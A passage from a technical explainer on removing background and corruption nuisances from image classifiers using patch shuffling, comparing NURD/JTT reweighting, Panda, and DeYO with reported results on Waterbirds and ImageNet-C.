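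These gains seem to come from removing information about the bird. When Puli and colleagues ran NURD with a biased model trained on intact images, accuracy stayed below 70%. To measure how much information about the bird remains after shuffling, they built a version of Waterbirds in which the background is unrelated to the label. Models trained on intact images reached 86% accuracy. With shuffled images, accuracy was 73% for 56-pixel tiles, 64% for 28-pixel tiles and 58% for 14-pixel tiles, where chance is 50%. On the original training data, the biased model for 14-pixel tiles reached at least 85%, so it relied mostly on the background.

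The method still works when the scrambled images keep some semantic information. NURD scored 84.9% with 56-pixel tiles, and JTT scored between 88.9% and 89.3% for every tile size from 7 to 56 pixels.

Waterbirds is a favourable test, though, because the background fills most of the picture. Adding random noise to every pixel, with no shuffling, raised NURD's accuracy to 82.0%. Puli and colleagues explain that noise hides the bird, which occupies only a few patches, more effectively than the background, which is visible in nearly all of them.

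Shuffling helps JTT more when the nuisance is less reliable. In a version of Waterbirds where the background predicts the label only 75% of the time, ordinary JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%, slightly above the 76.1% of ordinary training. JTT with shuffled images reached 84.6%. An ordinary first model is less likely to rely on a weak nuisance, so its mistakes are a worse guide to which birds are on the wrong background.

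### Why outside knowledge is necessary

No method can always learn to avoid nuisances from labelled images alone. Puli and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm there is a task where the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than chance in some other setting, even though a single rule is right 90% of the time in every setting.

The proof uses the two imaginary worlds described earlier, which can produce identical training data. Only 16 rules can turn two numbers, each 1 or −1, into a label. Puli and colleagues check all of them in two extreme settings of the first world, one where the nuisance always matches the label and one where it never does. Only the rule that copies the first number beats chance in both settings, and it fails in the second world. So no rule beats chance in every setting of both worlds.

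Shuffling adds outside knowledge by assuming that the class depends on how the parts of an image fit together and that the nuisance doesn't. If this assumption is false, reweighting can fail in two ways.

#### Semantic features inside a tile

Suppose the background is irrelevant, but the beak fits inside a tile and indicates the right kind of bird 90% of the time. The biased model learns to use the beak. Birds with typical beaks get a weight of 0.56 and birds with misleading beaks get 5, the same weights as in the background example. In the weighted data the beak is unrelated to the label, so the second model learns to ignore a good cue. The uniform loss also teaches a model to ignore such cues.

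#### Nuisances larger than a tile

In the earlier example of dogs that often appear beside cows, shuffling hides the dogs from the biased model. The weights therefore don't correct for the dogs, and the second model can still use them to recognise cows.

Puli and colleagues had a similar problem with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 surrounded by coloured squares. Each square's colour depended on its position, so shuffling would have destroyed the nuisance. They masked the digit instead, which raised accuracy from 51.7% to 71.1%. The digit predicts the label only 75% of the time, so 71.1% was close to the best possible result.

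### Vision transformers on Waterbirds

Puli and colleagues used only convolutional networks for images, a ResNet-18 for NURD and a ResNet-50 for JTT. The weights are assigned to the training images, so they could also be used to train a vision transformer, though a well-pretrained one may need reweighting less.

Ghosal and Li took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds with no correction. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, about the same as JTT with shuffled images. They also pasted each bird onto both kinds of background. The model's answer stayed the same on both for 93.9% of the birds it classified correctly. This is direct evidence that the model relied little on the background, regardless of how it would score on shuffled images.

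The choice of pretraining dataset makes a large difference to worst-group accuracy. Swin-Base reached 87.5% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k but only 61.7% after ImageNet-1k. For DeiT-III-Base, the figures were 82.5% and 69.6%. Good pretrained features alone are not enough, since the ViT-B/16 scored only 68.3% when Ghosal and Li trained just a new last layer.

The models also need counterexamples. With a tenth of the training data, which included only five waterbirds on land, DeiT-III-Base's score fell from 82.5% to 60.6%. Reweighting would be difficult here too, because a large model can memorise five photographs however heavily they are weighted.

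Corrections that don't use shuffling can greatly help weaker vision transformers. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that one such correction raised a small ViT's worst-group accuracy from 67.1% to 89.1%. *$A^2$* (2026) lists 94.0% for a DINOv2-pretrained ViT-B with a correction that requires labelled groups.

Distinguishing two classes of bird is an easy case, however. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) includes a test with 200 species, in which a ViT-B with DINOv2 pretraining scored 91.6% on ordinary backgrounds and 68.4% on unfamiliar ones. Similar species differ only in small details, so a model may gain more from using the background.

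### Subtracting the damage at test time

Reweighting requires the training data and a new round of training. Test-time adaptation instead corrects a trained model as unlabelled test images arrive. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses scrambled images to do this for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with one vector for each class name.

The aim is to correct for damage such as noise or blur. This kind of nuisance is a disturbance to the image and need not be related to the label in training. Damage can push predictions towards particular classes regardless of what the images show. If noise makes image features resemble CLIP's vector for "frog", too many noisy images will be classified as frogs.

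For each batch of test images, Panda works as follows:

1. Cut all the images into 32-pixel tiles and put the tiles into one pool. A batch of 100 images at 224 × 224 pixels gives 4,900 tiles.
2. Assemble new images from randomly chosen tiles, one for every ten originals. Ten new images use 490 of the tiles.
3. Compute the features of the new images and average them. Call the average $\bar n$.
4. Replace each original feature vector $v_i$ with $v_i - \beta \bar n$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and classify as usual.

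Mixing tiles from many photographs makes Panda less sensitive to local cues that survive shuffling. If Panda subtracted the features of a dog's own shuffled photograph, it could remove the evidence of fur along with the noise. In a mixture of 100 photographs, one dog's fur contributes very little, while every tile contains the noise. Deng and colleagues found that Panda worked significantly worse when they shuffled each image separately or left out the averaging.

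For CLIP alone, the correction is simpler than it looks. The score for class $c$, with class vector $t_c$, becomes

$$(v_i - \beta \bar n)^\top t_c = v_i^\top t_c - \beta\,\bar n^\top t_c.$$

The last term is the same for every image in the batch, so Panda subtracts a fixed amount from each class's score. This amount is larger for classes that the damage biases the model towards. Suppose a noisy image of a cat scores 0.24 for "cat" and 0.26 for "frog", while the averaged mixture scores 0.18 and 0.22. With $\beta = 1$, the corrected scores are 0.06 for "cat" and 0.04 for "frog", so the model classifies the image correctly.

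#### How much subtraction can help

Deng and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified case with two classes and a one-dimensional feature. The feature is the sum of a class part with variance 1 and an independent damage part with variance $s^2$. The true label is the sign of the class part, and the classifier outputs the sign of the sum. Without correction, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{s}.$$

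At severity $s = 1$, the two parts are equally large and the accuracy is 75.0%. Now subtract $\beta n$, where $n$ has the same variance as the damage, a correlation of $r$ with it and no correlation with the class part. The accuracy becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1 - r^2 + (\beta - r)^2}}.$$

The best choice is $\beta = r$. With $r = 0.8$, the square root is 0.6, so the remaining damage is 60% as large as before and accuracy rises to 82.8%.

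The benefit depends on a good measurement and a suitable $\beta$. If $r$ is only 0.2, the best possible accuracy is 75.3%. Using $\beta = 0.8$ would then reduce accuracy to 72.8%, because the subtraction would add more error than it removed.

The theorem also assumes that the measurement contains no information about the class. That would be doubtful if every image in a batch showed a dog, since the average would then contain features of dogs and the correction would count against the right answer. If a batch had many kinds of damage, $\bar n$ would not match any of them well.

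#### Results

Deng and colleagues tested Panda with vision transformers on images at the most severe level of damage. On ImageNet-C, it raised the accuracy of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 from 24.5% to 26.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of CIFAR-10, it raised a ViT-B/32's accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6%.

The largest gain came from combining Panda with Tent, an earlier method that adjusts a few of the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Adding Panda raised Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 62.8% to 71.1%. Tent learns from the model's own predictions, so if noise already makes the model predict "frog" too often, Tent can make it even more confident that noisy images are frogs. With Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy rose slightly and then collapsed during the test, while the combination stayed much more accurate. On ImageNet-C, Panda raised Tent's accuracy by 2.9 points.

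Tile size may be one reason for the difference between the datasets. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and Deng and colleagues enlarge them to 224. A 32-pixel tile then covers less than 5 × 5 original pixels, too few to show much of an object. A tile of the same size in an ImageNet photograph can contain an eye or a beak.

Panda added less than 10% to the running time of every method they tried, because ten extra images serve a whole batch.

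### Choosing which test images to learn from

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), which uses shuffling to decide which test images a model should learn from. To avoid learning from wrong answers, earlier methods chose images with low entropy, on which the model is confident. But a model can be confident for bad reasons. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the model was least accurate on the quarter of images with the lowest entropy.

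DeYO adds a second requirement. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer for the intact image $x$, and $x'$ is a shuffled copy, it computes

$$\mathrm{PLPD} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x').$$

PLPD stands for "pseudo-label probability difference". A large value means that the answer depended on the arrangement of the image. DeYO learns only from images with low entropy and a PLPD above a threshold, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and higher PLPD. PLPD thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best.

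Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for each of two photographs. Shuffling the patches lowers the probability by 0.40, to 0.55, for the first photograph and by 0.05, to 0.90, for the second. DeYO therefore learns from the first and skips the second, where the model may have relied on the water.

PLPD is an imperfect measure of reliance. In the earlier two-class example, shape was the stronger cue, but shuffling lowered the probability by only about 0.05, so DeYO would reject that image. Such mistakes are tolerable because DeYO only needs enough good images to learn from.

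The selection improves the accuracy of the answers the model learns from. On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, the model correctly classified 33.5% of the low-entropy images with low PLPD and 49.1% of those with high PLPD. The high-PLPD images were the ones kept, so about half of the answers it learned from were still wrong.

On Waterbirds, DeYO raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.9%, while Tent lowered it to 54.1%. When the mix of classes varied sharply during the test on ImageNet-C, a base-size vision transformer scored 29.9% without adaptation, 54.8% with the best earlier method, and 62.3% with DeYO.

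Shuffling accounts for only part of these gains. In a separate test with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Tent scored 43.1%, selection and weighting by entropy alone scored 47.4%, and the full method scored 48.6%.

DeYO can also make a model much less accurate. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a ResNet-50 that received one image at a time. Accuracy averaged 42.9% on ImageNet-C but was only 18.9% on foggy images. Hwang, Oh and colleagues' own method, which doesn't use shuffling, scored 49.6% on average and 59.0% on fog. In Lee and colleagues' own version of this test, DeYO scored 20.7% on fog, while the unadapted model scored 33.6%.

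Adding Panda to DeYO raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 29.0% to 31.2%. When Deng and colleagues instead replaced DeYO's use of shuffling with their own subtraction, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on CIFAR-100-C but only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods make different demands on the scramble:

| Method | What the scramble has to do | What else the method needs |
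|---|---|---|
| Separating losses | Remove the cues that the model should use | Training that doesn't just teach the model to detect seams |
| Reweighting | Remove those cues and keep everything the nuisance reveals about the label | Enough training images that break the usual pattern |
| Panda | Remove the objects on average over a batch and keep the damage | A batch with varied objects and similar damage |
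| DeYO | Disturb the object's shape more than the nuisance | A model that is often right about the images it selects |

DeYO has the weakest requirement of these methods, since shuffling only has to change the model's answer more when the answer depends on shape. It can therefore use large tiles, even though Puli and colleagues found that 56-pixel tiles still reveal a good deal about the bird. DeYO worked best with a 4 × 4 grid, which gives tiles of this size in a 224-pixel image.

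Reweighting is a better choice than a separating loss when there are few classes, the suspected nuisance is local, and there are a reasonable number of counterexamples. It corrects only for associations in the training data, and the weights are easy to inspect. If the images with the largest weights are waterbirds on land, the biased model is probably relying on the background. If they are birds with unusual beaks, shuffling has left too much of the bird intact.

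A separating loss makes more sense than reweighting when the training data has no counterexamples. If every waterbird in the data were on water, there would be no waterbirds on land to give more weight to, but a loss could still use the shuffled copy of each photograph to discourage reliance on water.

A loss is also easier to use than reweighting when there are many classes. With a thousand equally common classes, an image gets a weight of 0.002 if the biased model gives its label a probability of 0.5, and a weight of 100 if the probability is 0.00001. A few unusual or mislabelled photographs could then dominate training. Puli and colleagues' image experiments all had two classes, so they don't show whether reweighting would work on ImageNet.

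Someone who has only a finished model can't use either approach. Panda is safer for batches of similarly damaged images because, used alone, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so an error in one batch can't affect the next. DeYO suits misleading backgrounds better, since averaging over a batch would mix water and land. DeYO changes the model as it runs, so it is sensible to keep a copy of the original and regularly check the updated model on a few labelled images.
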